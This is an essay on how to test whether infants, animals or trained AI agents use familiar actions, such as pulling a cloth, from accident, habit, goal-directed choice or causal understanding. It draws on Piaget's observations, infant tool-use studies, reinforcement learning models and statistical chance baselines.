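# Causal understanding or coordinated habit: how to test agents that use familiar actions as means

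## Four explanations of the same successful action

People, animals and trained computer programs often reach a result by doing something else first. A cook drags a chair to a shelf to get at a jar, and a program playing a video game pushes a block aside to go through the door behind it. Psychologists call this means-end behaviour, where the first act is the means and the result it makes possible is the end. The means is often a familiar action, such as pulling, pushing or hitting, that the agent already performs for its own sake or for some other result. The act alone is therefore poor evidence of why the agent performed it this time. The agent may know what the act will bring about, or it may have picked up a sequence that happens to work. Both kinds of agent can succeed equally well as long as nothing around them changes, so developmental psychologists, animal learning researchers and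 artificial intelligence researchers all face the problem of telling them apart.

Suppose a toy lies on a cloth, out of the agent's reach, but the near edge of the cloth is within reach. The agent pulls the cloth, which brings the toy closer, and picks up the toy. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget watched infants do similar things, but the agent could also be a crow or a robot arm, provided it is a learned agent, meaning that its way of acting came from experience or training and was not written by hand. At least four explanations fit this behavior.

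The least interesting explanation is accident. The agent pulled the cloth because cloth is pleasant to pull, then found a toy within reach and took it. It needed to know how to grasp a nearby object, but not that pulling a cloth brings the toy on it closer. Accident is a more serious rival than it sounds, because almost any tug brings the toy closer. *The emergence of use of a rake-like tool*, a study of infants learning to use tools, suggests that many early successes came about this way. A small movement of the cloth moves the toy, and the infant notices and reaches for it. If this explanation is right, the agent should pull the cloth about as often when the toy has been taken away.

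A coordinated habit requires more learning. In a habit, a situation triggers an act that brought reward in that situation before, regardless of how much the agent now wants the result. A coordinated habit links several such acts, each triggered by the situation that the previous one leaves. Seeing a toy on a distant cloth triggers a pull, and then seeing the toy close by triggers a grasp. The agent doesn't need to expect anything at either step. Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues (2019), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, raise this possibility for apparent means-end acts in general: the infant may have learned to associate the sight of the object with pulling, without any notion of a goal. With enough practice, the steps can become a single unit. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of a regular tea drinker,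 for whom putting the bag in the pot, pouring the water and filling the cup have become one action, "make tea", whose parts follow automatically once it has begun. Changing what the agent wants can reveal a habit. If an agent acting from habit has played with the toy until it is sick of it (psychologists call this kind of change outcome devaluation), it still pulls when it next sees the toy on the cloth.

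Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, set two conditions for goal-directed action: the behaviour reflects knowledge of the relation between the act and its consequences, and the agent wants the outcome at the moment of choice. A goal-directed agent pulls the cloth because it expects this to bring the toy and it wants the toy. If it loses interest in the toy, it would leave the cloth alone. To test the first condition, an adult can hand the toy over just as often when the agent sits still. Pulling then makes no difference, so an agent that was pulling to get the toy should pull less, while an agent with a habit has no such reason to stop.

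An agent can know that a pull brings the toy without knowing why. Cheke, Loissel and Clayton (2012), in *How Do Children Solve Aesop's Fable?*, distinguish understanding *that* one event causes another, which they call causal reasoning, from understanding *why* it does, which they call mechanistic inference. Causal understanding, the fourth explanation of the successful pull, is knowledge of why. The agent knows what makes the means work, and can therefore predict when it will fail and what would work instead. The cloth brings the toy because the toy rests on it. If an experimenter moves the toy a hand's breadth to the side, so that it lies beside the cloth at the same distance from the agent, an agent that understands this will not pull the cloth to get it. An agent that has learned only "pull, and the toy comes" may well pull, expecting the toy to come.

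### The cloth as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents learn from reward, has terms for stating some of these differences exactly. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the usual formal set-up, a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, the reward expected in each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less than immediate reward.

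A first model of the cloth task needs only three states. In *far*, the toy is on the cloth and out of reach; in *near*, it is on the cloth and within reach; in *held*, the agent has the toy and the episode ends. The actions are *pull*, *reach* and *wait*. Pulling in *far* leads to *near*, reaching in *near* leads to *held*, and all other actions leave the state unchanged. The reward, a number the agent receives for each outcome, is 1 on arriving in *held* and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9.

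Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to select actions, which gives each action a probability in each state. The best policy here is to pull in the state *far* and reach in the state *near*. An agent with a coordinated habit, an agent acting for the toy and an agent that understands about support can all have exactly this policy, so watching them succeed a hundred times will not tell them apart. They differ in how they arrived at the policy and in what would make it change.

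According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), "a reward signal defines the goal of the agent". That is true of the task as the trainer has set it up, but it does not follow that the trained agent represents the toy as something to get. A model-free learner does not need such a representation.

Model-free learning works by storing a value for each action in each state and correcting it after each attempt. In Q-learning, the standard method of this kind, the correction is

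new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + 0.9 × best stored value in the next state − old value).

Suppose every value starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent stumbles on the right sequence. The pull earns no reward and leads to a state with no stored value, so its value stays at 0. The reach earns a reward of 1, so its value in *near* rises to 0.5. On the second success, the pull leads to a state where reaching is worth 0.5, so the value of pulling rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. After many repetitions, reaching is worth 1 and pulling is worth 0.9. The agent now pulls promptly and reliably, but it has stored no information that pulling moves the toy. The example also shows that a lucky first success is enough to start the process of forming a habit.

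In model-based learning, the agent learns what leads to what and what the results are worth, and uses that knowledge to choose. To value a pull in *far*, it looks ahead: pulling leads to *near*, reaching from there leads to *held*, and *held* is worth 1, which the delay reduces to 0.9, the same value as before. If the toy becomes worthless, the model-based agent repeats the calculation with 0 in place of 1 and has no reason to pull. The model-free agent still has a stored value of 0.9 for pulling. The first time it pulls, takes the toy and gets no reward, only the value of reaching falls. The value of pulling starts to fall on the next attempt. Carvalho and colleagues explain the general point in terms of locality. When one part of the environment changes, one part of a model changes with it, whereas stored values depend on long chains of events, so the agent has to relearn many of them.

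Dolan and Dayan match model-based control with goal-directed action and model-free control with habit, and they describe the two methods as ends of a spectrum. The match is a good one, but it leaves out causal understanding, which an agent can lack while being model-based and goal-directed in the full sense. A fourth state, *beside*, in which the toy lies next to the cloth, shows why. A model that is only a list of transitions has an entry for pulling in *far* but none for pulling in *beside*. If the agent mistakes *beside* for *far*, it will plan ahead correctly and still choose a useless pull. To avoid this, the model has to include the reason for the transition, which is that the toy moves with the cloth only while resting on it.

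The idea of intervention helps explain what is missing. To intervene is to change one part of a situation from outside, leaving the rest alone, and see what depends on it. The philosopher James Woodward based a theory of causation on this idea, which de Bruin (2014) summarizes roughly as follows: X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y. Someone who only watches a cloth and a toy move together cannot tell whether the cloth carries the toy or a hidden thread pulls both. They could find out by lifting the toy off the cloth and then pulling the cloth. An agent with causal understanding can predict the results of interventions it has never seen, at least for the mechanism it understands.

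The tester also intervenes, but on the decision problem. Removing the toy changes the starting state. Making it unwanted changes only the reward. Handing it over regardless of what the agent does changes what waiting leads to, and moving it beside the cloth changes what pulling leads to. Because each change leaves most of the problem as it was, the tester can infer from a difference in the agent's behaviour which part of the problem that behaviour depended on. How quickly the agent adjusts matters as much as whether it does, because a model-free agent will also learn to wait if waiting is rewarded for long enough.

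### Why the four do not form a ladder

Accident, habit and goal-directed action explain what produced a particular pull, while causal understanding describes what the agent knows. An agent may have that knowledge even when something else produced the pull, so the list is not a progression from luck to insight.

Someone can learn to use a light switch, and use it deliberately and successfully for a lifetime, without knowing what happens behind the wall. *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* takes up Woodward's notion of egocentric learning, the ability to learn that one's own physical actions can cause certain outcomes, and attributes it to ordinary conditioning. Conversely, a person may understand why a corkscrew works and still fail to get the cork out.

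*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes newly learned behaviour as goal-directed at first and tending to become habitual after long training in similar conditions. So an agent that once pulled the cloth to get the toy, knowing why pulling worked, may after enough repetitions pull simply because it sees the cloth. It still has that knowledge, and may use it again when given an unfamiliar problem or, if it can talk, when asked. One absent-minded pull therefore doesn't show that the agent never understood cloths, even if the pull itself was habitual.

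*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* argues that the usual dichotomy between habit and goal-directed action is too simple, even for a single act. It proposes asking whether the act is more strongly associated with a certain context or with a wanted outcome. A man who drinks his after-work beer to get drunk would accept another drink with the same effect. Similarly, a child who wants the toy should be willing to get it another way, while a child with a cloth-pulling habit may not look for one. The difference is a matter of degree, which fits the cloth case well because a real agent may pull partly for the toy and partly because it always does.

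The tests also give stronger evidence when an agent's behaviour changes than when it doesn't. If an agent stops pulling once it no longer wants the toy, that is positive evidence that the toy mattered. Continued pulling is much weaker evidence of habit. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that the agent may be confused or forgetful, or may have trouble connecting what it believes about the outcome with what it wants, and that none of these is a habit. *Stimulus control of habits* makes a related statistical objection, that inferring a habit from insensitivity treats the absence of a difference between groups as a finding. Accident and habit are therefore easier to exclude than the two more flattering explanations, because a change in behaviour counts against them, whereas excluding the other two relies on a lack of change.

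| Explanation | Change that can exclude it | Result that counts against it | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Remove the toy and leave the cloth | The agent pulls the bare cloth much less often | The toy may only have drawn the eye, and then the hand, towards the cloth |
| Coordinated habit | Make the toy unwanted, then test without letting the agent relearn | The agent pulls less from the first attempt | The agent may have lost interest in everything, including the toy |
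| Goal-directed action | Let the toy arrive just as often without a pull | The agent goes on pulling as before | The agent may not have noticed the change, or may enjoy pulling |
| Causal understanding | Put the toy beside the cloth | The agent pulls as readily as before | A practised agent may pull from habit although it knows better |

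## How infants come to use familiar actions as means

Psychologists have studied means-end behaviour most closely in babies, and they still argue about it largely in Piaget's terms. In the 1920s and early 1930s, Piaget kept notes on his own three children, Jacqueline, Lucienne and Laurent. He watched them and tried small experiments on them, with no second observer to check what he saw. Piaget (1986), in *O Nascimento da Inteligência na Criança*, the Portuguese edition of *The Origins of Intelligence in Children*, sorts these observations into six stages, from the newborn's reflexes to the inventions of a child in its second year. Acts that a child first performs for their own sake become means during the third, fourth and fifth stages.

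### Piaget's criterion for intention

Piaget needed a way to tell an intentional act from a habit, and he complained that nothing is so hard to define as intention. He considered calling an act intentional when a representation guides it. If "representation" means thinking in signs, such as words, this definition rules out intentional acts before a baby can talk, and if it means any awareness of meaning, the definition includes almost every reflex. He could not use mental images as the criterion either, since he thought they develop late, as a product of intelligent action.

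Piaget judged how intentional a behaviour was by the number of intermediate acts between whatever sets it off and the result the child wants. A two-month-old who sucks its thumb performs none, because getting the hand to the mouth is all it wanted. An eight-month-old who pushes an obstacle away to reach something behind it performs at least one, because pushing the obstacle does not itself satisfy the want. Piaget believed that a child's awareness of where its act is heading grows with the number of intermediate acts, which makes intention a matter of degree. As a working rule, he dated the beginnings of intention to when a child stops merely exercising its own body (sucking, looking, grasping) and starts to act on things and use the relations between them.

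Counting steps isn't enough to tell the use of means from a coordinated habit, because a habit has intermediate steps too. The neuroscientist Adele Diamond gives a more usable form of the criterion in a passage quoted by Rodríguez and Moreno-Llanos (2020) in *A Pragmatic Turn in the Study of Early Executive Functions*. When an infant reaches for a toy, she writes, it is hard to know whether the sight of the toy simply triggered the reach. Piaget was willing to infer intention when the infant searched for something out of sight, or acted on an object "of no particular interest" to get one that it wanted. That last condition is important but can be hard to apply, because babies find cloths, cords and boxes interesting, and an observer can't always tell when one of them is only a tool.

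### From shaking dolls to clearing the way

The third stage begins once a baby can grasp what it sees. The baby does something that happens to have an interesting effect on its surroundings, then tries to repeat the effect. For example, an infant who tugs a cord hanging from the crib's hood and sees the toys above shake will tug again. Piaget called this a secondary circular reaction. He did not count it as fully intentional, because the baby wants the effect only after it has happened, and then repeats whatever it was doing at the time.

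At 3 months and 5 days (observation 94), Lucienne kicked in her pram, which made the dolls hanging from the hood swing. She looked at them, smiled and kicked again. Piaget could not tell whether she was trying to move the dolls or just kicking as she usually did when she was happy. That evening he swung the dolls himself while she lay quiet, and she kicked again, but this did not settle the question. The next day she began to kick as soon as she saw the dolls, this time with steady attention and no smile. Piaget took the missing smile as a sign that she was now trying to move them, and by the time she was 3 months and 16 days old he considered this beyond dispute.

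Two further observations come close to a proper test of what a baby has learned. At almost five months (observation 95), Lucienne lay with a doll hanging over her feet. She moved her feet slowly until she felt the doll and then kicked harder. Some three weeks later Piaget hung it at different heights and to either side, and each time she first tried to reach it with her feet. Jacqueline, at 5 months and 8 days (observation 96), also kicked a doll that hung near her feet. But when he moved it above her face, where no part of her could touch it, she waved her arms, trunk and legs just as before, with her eyes on the doll. Lucienne had apparently learned that her feet had to touch it. Jacqueline had connected the doll's movement with her own movement in general, if she had connected them at all. Piaget admits that he has no proof in her case that she was not merely excited, and he relies on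 the resemblance to his other two children. (Later experimenters who tied infants' legs to a mobile could compare kicking that worked with kicking that didn't.)

Observation 120, which Rodríguez and Moreno-Llanos reproduce, falls between Piaget's third and fourth stages. When Laurent was 6 months and 1 day old, Piaget put a large piece of paper on the hood of his bassinet, resting against the string that ran from the hood to the handle. Laurent reached for the paper and failed to get it, then shook himself and waved his arms, as he always did when something he wanted was too far away. Then he seemed to look for the string, pulled it harder and harder while staring at the paper, and let go when the paper was about to fall so that he could reach for it. He did this several times. Piaget wrote that the behaviour "gave me the impression" that the paper was its goal, but that he could not demonstrate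 this.

Piaget's caution was sensible. Laurent may have pulled the string only because he saw something exciting, much as he would wave his arms, and happened to bring the paper down. Letting go of the string at the right moment is better evidence of purpose, but a baby will reach for a paper that slides close enough, whatever he was doing before. To find out whether Laurent pulled the string to get the paper, Piaget would have had to put the paper where the string could not move it and see whether Laurent still pulled.

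The fourth stage starts at eight or nine months and lasts until about the first birthday. The child now has a goal before acting and, on meeting an obstacle, tries familiar actions until one works. In Piaget's best-known example, Laurent strikes his father's hand aside to get at a matchbox behind it. Laurent had long enjoyed hitting things, and he now used hitting to clear the way. Rodríguez and Moreno-Llanos point out that such an act reverses an order, since the child thinks of the goal first but must carry out the means first. The child must hold back, at least briefly, from reaching straight for the box. However, a frustrated swipe would also have cleared the way. To rule that out, one would need to know how often Laurent struck at the hand when there was nothing behind it.

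Researchers still use tasks of this type. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* includes one from a 1998 study. The experimenter puts a toy goat on the table, covers it with an upturned clear plastic box and asks the child to get the toy. All the children in the 1998 study passed at nine months, which agrees with the age Piaget gave. The child gets one point for removing the box, so a baby who removes it only because they like picking up boxes also gets the point.

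In the fifth stage, early in the second year, the child finds new means by varying its actions and watching the results. Piaget's main examples are drawing in a support with an object on it, pulling a string and using a stick. He remarked that Laurent discovered the stick "almost without trial and error", which sounds more like the sixth stage, where the child works out the solution before acting. In the standard example of the sixth stage, a child wants a thimble from a matchbox that is open only a crack. After poking at it without success, the child stops, studies the gap while slowly opening and closing its mouth, and then slips a finger in and opens the box.

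### Pulling a cloth before the first birthday

Piaget placed pulling a cloth to get a toy in the fifth stage. The psychologist Peter Willatts argued that babies solve this problem several months earlier. In three longitudinal studies, published in 1999, he repeatedly tested infants between six and eight months old with a toy lying on a cloth. He varied the toy's distance and, as a control, also gave them the cloth without a toy. By eight months, the infants treated a cloth with a toy on it differently from a bare one and adjusted their pulling to the toy's distance.

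A later study found the change at about the same age. In *Means-end problem solving in infancy*, Babik, Baraldi Cunha and colleagues (2019) tested 23 infants at 6, 9, 12, 18 and 24 months. The infants could get an object by pulling the towel or rotating the turntable it rested on. Intentional behaviour appeared at 6.9 months with the towel and at 10.8 months with the turntable. The researchers did not test the infants between six and nine months, so the 6.9-month figure must be an average or an estimate for the group, and is less precise than its decimal place suggests.

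The gap of almost four months between the two tasks is more informative than either age. In both tasks, the object moves because it rests on something that moves. If babies needed only to understand this, they should succeed at both tasks at about the same age, unless turning is a harder movement than pulling. Luck is also more likely to help with the towel, because nearly any tug brings the object closer, whereas a tug straight towards oneself does little to turn a turntable. The earlier age for the towel may therefore include successes that required less understanding. Babik and colleagues also report potential transfer of knowledge from one task to the other, first seen at nine months. They are right to call it only potential, because infants who improve on both tasks with age will look as though one task has helped with the other.

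Observers usually decide whether a baby pulled on purpose by watching its eyes. *Twelve-Month-Old Infants Anticipatorily Plan Their Actions According to Expected Object Weight* studied how hard infants pull a cloth with a block on it. It counted a pull as aimed at the block only if the infant looked at the block before reaching for the cloth and kept looking while pulling. It measured how many pulls were too weak to move the block. The infants had learned in training how heavy each block was, and they matched their effort on the cloth to the weight they expected. This is stronger evidence of purpose than a look, because it ties the pull to a property of the block that the cloth does not have. It still leaves open whether the infants thought ahead or had learned to pull hard whenever they saw a certain block.

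### A rake that may or may not touch the toy

*The emergence of use of a rake-like tool* (2014), by Jacqueline Fagard, Lauriane Rat-Fischer and Kevin O'Regan, gives the most detailed record of babies succeeding without knowing how. The researchers followed five infants from the age of 12 months until each could use a small T-shaped cardboard rake to bring in a toy, which one did at 16 months, three at 18 and one at 20. Across 389 trials, they varied the positions of the toy and rake. The toy was fixed to the rake, within its head (touching it or with a small gap), or off to one side. In a last arrangement, the experimenter put the toy out of reach and handed the infant the rake.

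| Average age at session | Toy fixed to the rake | Toy within the rake's head | Toy apart from the rake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 13 months | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| 14 months | 100% | 39% | 8% |
| 15 months | 100% | 39% | 14% |
| 17 months | 100% | 96% | 13% |
| 18 months | 100% | 90% | 75% |

The table gives the share of trials in which the infants got the toy, for whatever reason. In the middle column, where the toy lay within the rake's head, 12-month-olds got it half the time, mostly by seizing the rake at once and pulling. But almost any pull brings a toy in that position along, so Fagard and colleagues recorded these early retrievals as "ambiguous" and did not score them. They also classed as ambiguous the eight occasions on which an infant picked up the rake and gave it to an adult. The infant could have been asking for help, having seen that the rake could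 be used to get the toy, or just getting rid of the rake.

The researchers had three reasons for thinking that the early retrievals involved little understanding. The infants' success when the toy touched the rake fell over the next two sessions, although with so few infants the drop was only marginally significant. When a pull brought the toy only part of the way, the infants dropped the rake and pointed at the toy with an empty hand instead of pulling again. In several trials, they lifted the rake over or around the toy, put the rake aside and then pointed. They seemed to know that the toy wasn't attached to the rake, but not that the rake could still fetch it.

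The falling success also counts against the simplest account of habit. Each of those early pulls had ended with the toy in the infant's hand and about a minute to play with it, so a learner that stores values for its actions should have pulled more readily the next time. But when the toy was touching the rake, immediate successful pulls fell from 60% of trials in the first session to 47% in the second and 23% in the third. The sessions were a month apart and each included only a few trials, which may be too little practice to build a habit. Still, these infants seem to have succeeded by luck and learned nothing from it that lasted until the next visit.

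Between 16 and 20 months, the infants started to rake in toys that lay well apart from the rake, and to correct themselves when a movement went wrong. In the first half of an infant's first successful session, awkward or partial attempts made up 22% of trials and clean retrievals under 2%. In the second half, clean retrievals rose to 11%. Fagard and colleagues wanted to find out what prepares this change. They expected infants to spend more and more time touching or pushing the toy with the rake before using it as a tool, but none of the five did so consistently. The infants switched between pointing at the toy, playing with the rake and knocking the two together, in no common order, and needed between 23 and 35 trials with the toy apart from the rake before they succeeded.

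Demonstrations did not help much either. After an infant first failed to get a toy placed apart from the rake, an adult raked it in two or three times from the infant's side of the table. This raised the infants' scores only in the last session, around the age when they were about to succeed without help. Fagard and colleagues conclude that many small abilities, including attention, planning and familiarity with objects, combine fairly suddenly at about 18 months. Because the study included only five infants, this conclusion is a guess, though a reasonable one.

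They also describe two earlier experiments with spoons, in which a familiar action got in the way. In one, infants had to use a tool to turn on a light inside a box. They were willing to hold a new tool the way the experimenter showed them, but much less willing to hold a spoon in an unusual way, as if they had learned only which end of a spoon to hold and not what else it can do. In the other, the experimenter placed the spoon with its bowl towards the infant's preferred hand. Only the 19-month-olds took the handle with the other hand. Infants of 9 and 14 months used their preferred hand and either grabbed the bowl or twisted awkwardly to reach the handle.

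### Does the rake explain the cloth?

Fagard and colleagues think that much of what babies do with cloths may be the same sort of accident, and they reinterpret Willatts's results in this way. They suggest that an eight-month-old could be pulling automatically whenever it meets a cloth with a toy on it. It could also be noticing more at the edge of its vision than it used to, which would make it more likely to see the toy move and then look at it. Its arm movements could have grown larger, so that each pull brings the cloth further. Such a baby would get the toy more often and look at it more, and these are among the signs that lead observers to call a pull intentional.

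Willatts found a difference between a bare cloth and one with a toy on it, which is a serious problem for the idea that the pulls were accidents. It is less of a problem for the reinterpretation as Fagard and colleagues word it, because they suppose that the cloth and toy together trigger the pull. But this changes their explanation from accident to habit, perhaps unintentionally.

The adjustment to distance is harder for the reinterpretation to explain. Larger arm movements would account for older babies pulling further than younger ones, but not for the same baby pulling further when the toy is further away. A habit could still produce this adjustment through repeated tugs, if the sight of a toy still out of reach triggered another pull. It would be much harder to explain a baby whose first pull already suited the distance as acting from habit. In both cases, the behaviour differs from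 that of the one-year-olds with the rake, who gave up after a single pull that fell short. Eight-month-olds with a cloth seem to have at least some of what those infants lacked, so the rake results don't transfer to the cloth as neatly as the reinterpretation requires.

Jessica Sommerville and Amanda Woodward's 2005 study of ten-month-olds gives some support to each side. As a group, the infants did not succeed "planfully" with a cloth, which is surprising if most babies have mastered cloths by eight months. But when the toy sat on a rectangular box instead, infants of the same age pulled the box in a planned way to get the toy. Fagard and colleagues report this result and accept that it shows sensitivity to the causal structure of the task. That is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that infants have no practical notion of a means until about 18 months. Perhaps a stiff box makes it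 clearer that moving the near end moves the far end, while a cloth can bunch up and leave the toy where it was.

Fagard and colleagues' own results with the toy fixed to the rake support the same conclusion. At 12 months, every infant solved that problem on the first trial, looking at the toy from the start of the pull, and the researchers accept this as truly intentional. One could object that any pull works there too, and that the researchers don't trust the same kind of look in a younger baby with a cloth. The infants' first actions are better evidence. When the toy lay apart from the rake, infants often began by pointing at it or reaching for it, but they almost never did so when it was fixed to the rake. Because the infants, rake and toys were the same, this difference is good evidence that the infants took the connection into account, and it doesn't depend on an observer's opinion of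 any single pull.

Sommerville's group also found a link between what ten-month-olds can do and what they expect of other people. *Shifting goals* describes a method in which an infant watches a person use one object to get another until the infant loses interest. The experimenter then changes either the goal or the means, and if the infant looks longer at one of these changes, it was presumably attending to that part of the action. Infants who were good at pulling cloths attended more to the goal, and less skilled infants attended more to the means. The skilled infants might just have been more advanced in general, so the researchers trained a group of ten-month-olds to get a toy with a cane. Afterwards these infants looked longer when the goal changed than when the cane did. Infants who had no training, or who had only watched, showed no consistent pattern. Practice seems to have taught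 the trained infants what a cane is for, which is more than a habit of pulling would give them. However, the looking test measures how infants see someone else's action, not why they perform their own.

### Several strings, one toy

A baby who pulls a string tied to a toy may want the toy or may just like pulling. Offering several strings, with only one tied to the toy, should distinguish the two, and Jacquey and colleagues describe this choice as a way around the ambiguity of early means-end behaviour. A baby who picks at random from four strings will be right about a quarter of the time.

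Infants do badly when they have to choose the one string attached to a toy from among several. Fagard and colleagues cite 1990 work by Ann Brown in which children did not succeed straight away until well into their second year. In their own study, 14 infants aged 16 months were given four strings, only one of them connected to the toy, and rarely chose the right one. By that age babies have been pulling single strings for most of a year, so it is doubtful that their earlier successes depended on seeing that the string was attached to the toy.

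Four strings are also more confusing to look at than one, as Fagard and colleagues concede, and a baby may know that a string brings what is tied to it but still lose track of which string goes where. They prefer an explanation they consider simpler, that babies of this age do not yet have a practical notion of a means. But their own 12-month-olds distinguished a toy fixed to the rake from one lying next to it, so it isn't clear that this explanation is simpler. Infants of that age may well use a connection when they can easily see it but fail to search for one when they can't. Failure on the string task would then be evidence about their attention as much as about their understanding of causes, though repeated correct choices would be hard to explain as accidents.

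### What babies can be a standard for

The infant studies give little support for using age as a yardstick and saying, for example, that an animal or a machine performs like an eight-month-old. Infants begin to use a means intentionally at about 7 months with a towel, 11 months with a turntable, and 16 to 20 months with a rake that does not touch the toy. At 10 months, intentional use depends on whether the support is a cloth or a box. Experience also shifts these ages. In another study from Fagard's laboratory, infants who watched a parent use the rake several times at weekly intervals, without ever handling it, succeeded between two weeks and two months earlier than they otherwise would have.

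The order of difficulty is more dependable. In 1980 Elizabeth Bates and her colleagues gave 40 ten-month-olds a toy on a cloth or tied to a string, a toy touching a hoop or a crook, and a toy lying beside a crook or a stick. The infants did best when the toy and the tool could not come apart, less well when they only touched, and worst when there was a gap between them. The five infants with the rake followed the same order. A tester can use the same comparison with a quite different kind of learner, since it only requires varying the connection between object and tool and comparing the results.

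The samples are small, and Piaget's was the smallest. He thought Jacqueline lagged behind her sister because she was born in winter and had less exercise. He may be right, but three children from one family aren't enough to test that explanation. A sample of five infants can show that success can come and go, and suggest that there are several routes to it, but it can't show how common each route is.

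The findings also depend on how observers score what infants do. Fagard and colleagues gave an infant one point for interest in the toy alone or the rake alone, and two for bringing them together without trying to fetch the toy. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn*, a later article describing the same longitudinal work, gives one point for the toy, two for the rake and three for bringing them together. A baby who turns from the toy to chew the rake therefore scores higher only on the second scale. The later article also states that no infant succeeded straight after a demonstration before 18 months, but the original reports that one did so once at about 14 months, and not again until the final session.

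All these scores rest on the assumption that the baby is trying to do what the experimenter has in mind. Rodríguez and Moreno-Llanos doubt this is always true and recommend studying the challenges children set themselves, as they did with one boy they observed at a nursery school from 8 to 17 months of age. The infants with the rake wanted the toy at some point in every session. But some of those who hit the toy with the rake did not pick it up when it happened to land within reach, so at that moment they may have wanted only to hit it.

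## Ruling out accidental success

A count of successes means little unless the tester knows how many would have happened anyway. The simplest way to find out is to remove the goal, as Willatts did when he gave infants a cloth with no toy on it. These trials should be mixed unpredictably with the others, since an infant who gets them all at the end may pull less often because it is bored. Pulling the cloth in eight out of ten trials with a toy is much weaker evidence of purpose if the infant also pulls the bare cloth in seven out of ten.

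Taking the toy away shows how often the act happens without a goal, but not how often it succeeds by luck when the toy is present. The tester should also arrange the task so that careless handling fails, for example by putting the toy at the far end of a long cloth that takes several full pulls to bring in.

With a computer program, the tester can measure luck by running a policy that picks actions at random on the same task. In the three-state version of the cloth task, this policy is equally likely to pull, reach or wait at each step. To get the toy, it must pull once and then reach at any later step. It succeeds in about 90% of attempts if it has ten steps, but in only one attempt out of nine if it has two. A trained agent that succeeds 92% of the time with ten steps has therefore barely beaten chance, while the same score with two steps would be far above it. This baseline may still be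 too easy to beat if the agent tends to pull things anyway, as infants do. A fairer baseline would pick each action as often as the agent does when there is no toy to get.

Testers should also score the first trial separately. If an infant gets the toy by luck on the first trial, it may repeat the same action on the next nine, and its average score will reflect both what it already knew and what it learned during the test. But one trial per infant is very little evidence, and an infant in a strange room may do worse than it can. Artificial agents are easier to test in this respect because the tester can freeze their stored values, so that they learn nothing during the test and every trial is in effect a first trial.

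### Four strings and twelve trials

If an agent has to choose between several means and only one of them works, the tester can calculate how often guessing would succeed. Suppose there are four strings, one of them tied to a toy, and the tester picks the position of the connected string at random before each of twelve trials. An infant who is guessing has a 1 in 4 chance each time and will be right three times on average. The probability of exactly *k* correct choices is

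C(12, *k*) × (1/4)^*k* × (3/4)^(12 − *k*),

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the twelve trials are the correct ones. Adding up the results for *k* = 7 to 12 gives about 0.014, and including *k* = 6 raises this to about 0.054. Under the usual convention, which accepts a result if guessing would produce it less than 5% of the time, seven correct choices are enough and six are just too few.

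| Correct choices out of 12 | If the infant guesses | If it is right half the time | If it is right three times in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.158 | 0.81 | 0.997 |
| 6 or more | 0.054 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 7 or more | 0.014 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| 8 or more | 0.003 | 0.19 | 0.84 |

A strict threshold also fails many infants who are not guessing. An infant whose true success rate at picking the right string is 50%, twice the rate expected by chance, gets seven or more right in only 39% of tests. A pass by one infant out of many is also weak evidence. If 20 infants all guess, there is about a 25% chance that at least one gets seven or more right, so the tester should decide beforehand whether to judge individuals or the group.

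The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester leaves the connected string in the same place throughout, an infant who always pulls the leftmost string has a 1 in 4 chance of a perfect score, and the twelve trials provide no more evidence than one. Moving the connected string at random solves this problem, even if the infant favours one side. The same figures apply to twelve infants who take one trial each, so a tester can assess a group on first trials alone.

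An infant who chooses the connected string on every trial could still be acting out of habit. The perfect score shows that something about that string guides the choice, but the infant could learn what the string looks like without knowing what strings do. If pulling a string that touches a toy has worked before, at home or earlier in the session, seeing such a string may be enough to trigger a pull.

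Artificial agents can also memorize. If the connected string was third from the left in every training layout, a program may have learned to pull the third string. Testers therefore use layouts that were not part of the training. Success on these layouts rules out a memorized position, but the program may still be responding to a visual cue that all the layouts share.

Testers should also train several copies of the program, each from a different seed, the number that determines its random starting values and the random choices made in training. One copy may have had early luck that the others did not. Testers can learn a great deal about a single copy from ten thousand trials but very little about the training method, just as they would learn little about infants in general from ten thousand trials with one infant.

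### A ribbon between the leg and the mobile

Infants kick all the time, so it is hard to estimate how often a kick would succeed by chance. Piaget had this problem with Lucienne and her dolls. In the late 1960s, psychologists began to tie a ribbon from an infant's arm or leg to a mobile above the crib, so that moving the limb moved the mobile. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results. From about two months, infants move more when the ribbon connects them to the mobile than when it doesn't. At five to six months, they also move the connected limb more than the others, often within the first minute. According to the review, recent studies have found these effects harder to demonstrate than the early literature suggested.

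An infant might kick more just because a moving mobile is exciting. To rule this out, some experiments include a control group whose mobile moves about as often, but regardless of what the infants do. The closest match is a replay of the movements that other infants produced, so that both groups see the same movements but only one controls them. (Contingency degradation similarly weakens the link between action and outcome, but for an agent that has already learned it.) Six-month-olds who control the mobile move more than those who watch a replay, so excitement can't be the whole explanation.

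Many researchers took this as evidence that young infants have a sense of agency, meaning that they experience themselves as the cause of what happens. In 2018, Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and three colleagues challenged this interpretation with a simulated infant they called a "babybot". As Spisak and colleagues describe it, the babybot has four limbs, each of which can be at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. At every step, each limb can move up, move down or stay still. If an effect follows a movement, the babybot becomes more likely to repeat that movement. Movements of the connected limb set off the mobile, so the babybot repeats them more and more. It becomes more likely to repeat movements of the other limbs only when they happen to coincide with a movement of the connected limb.

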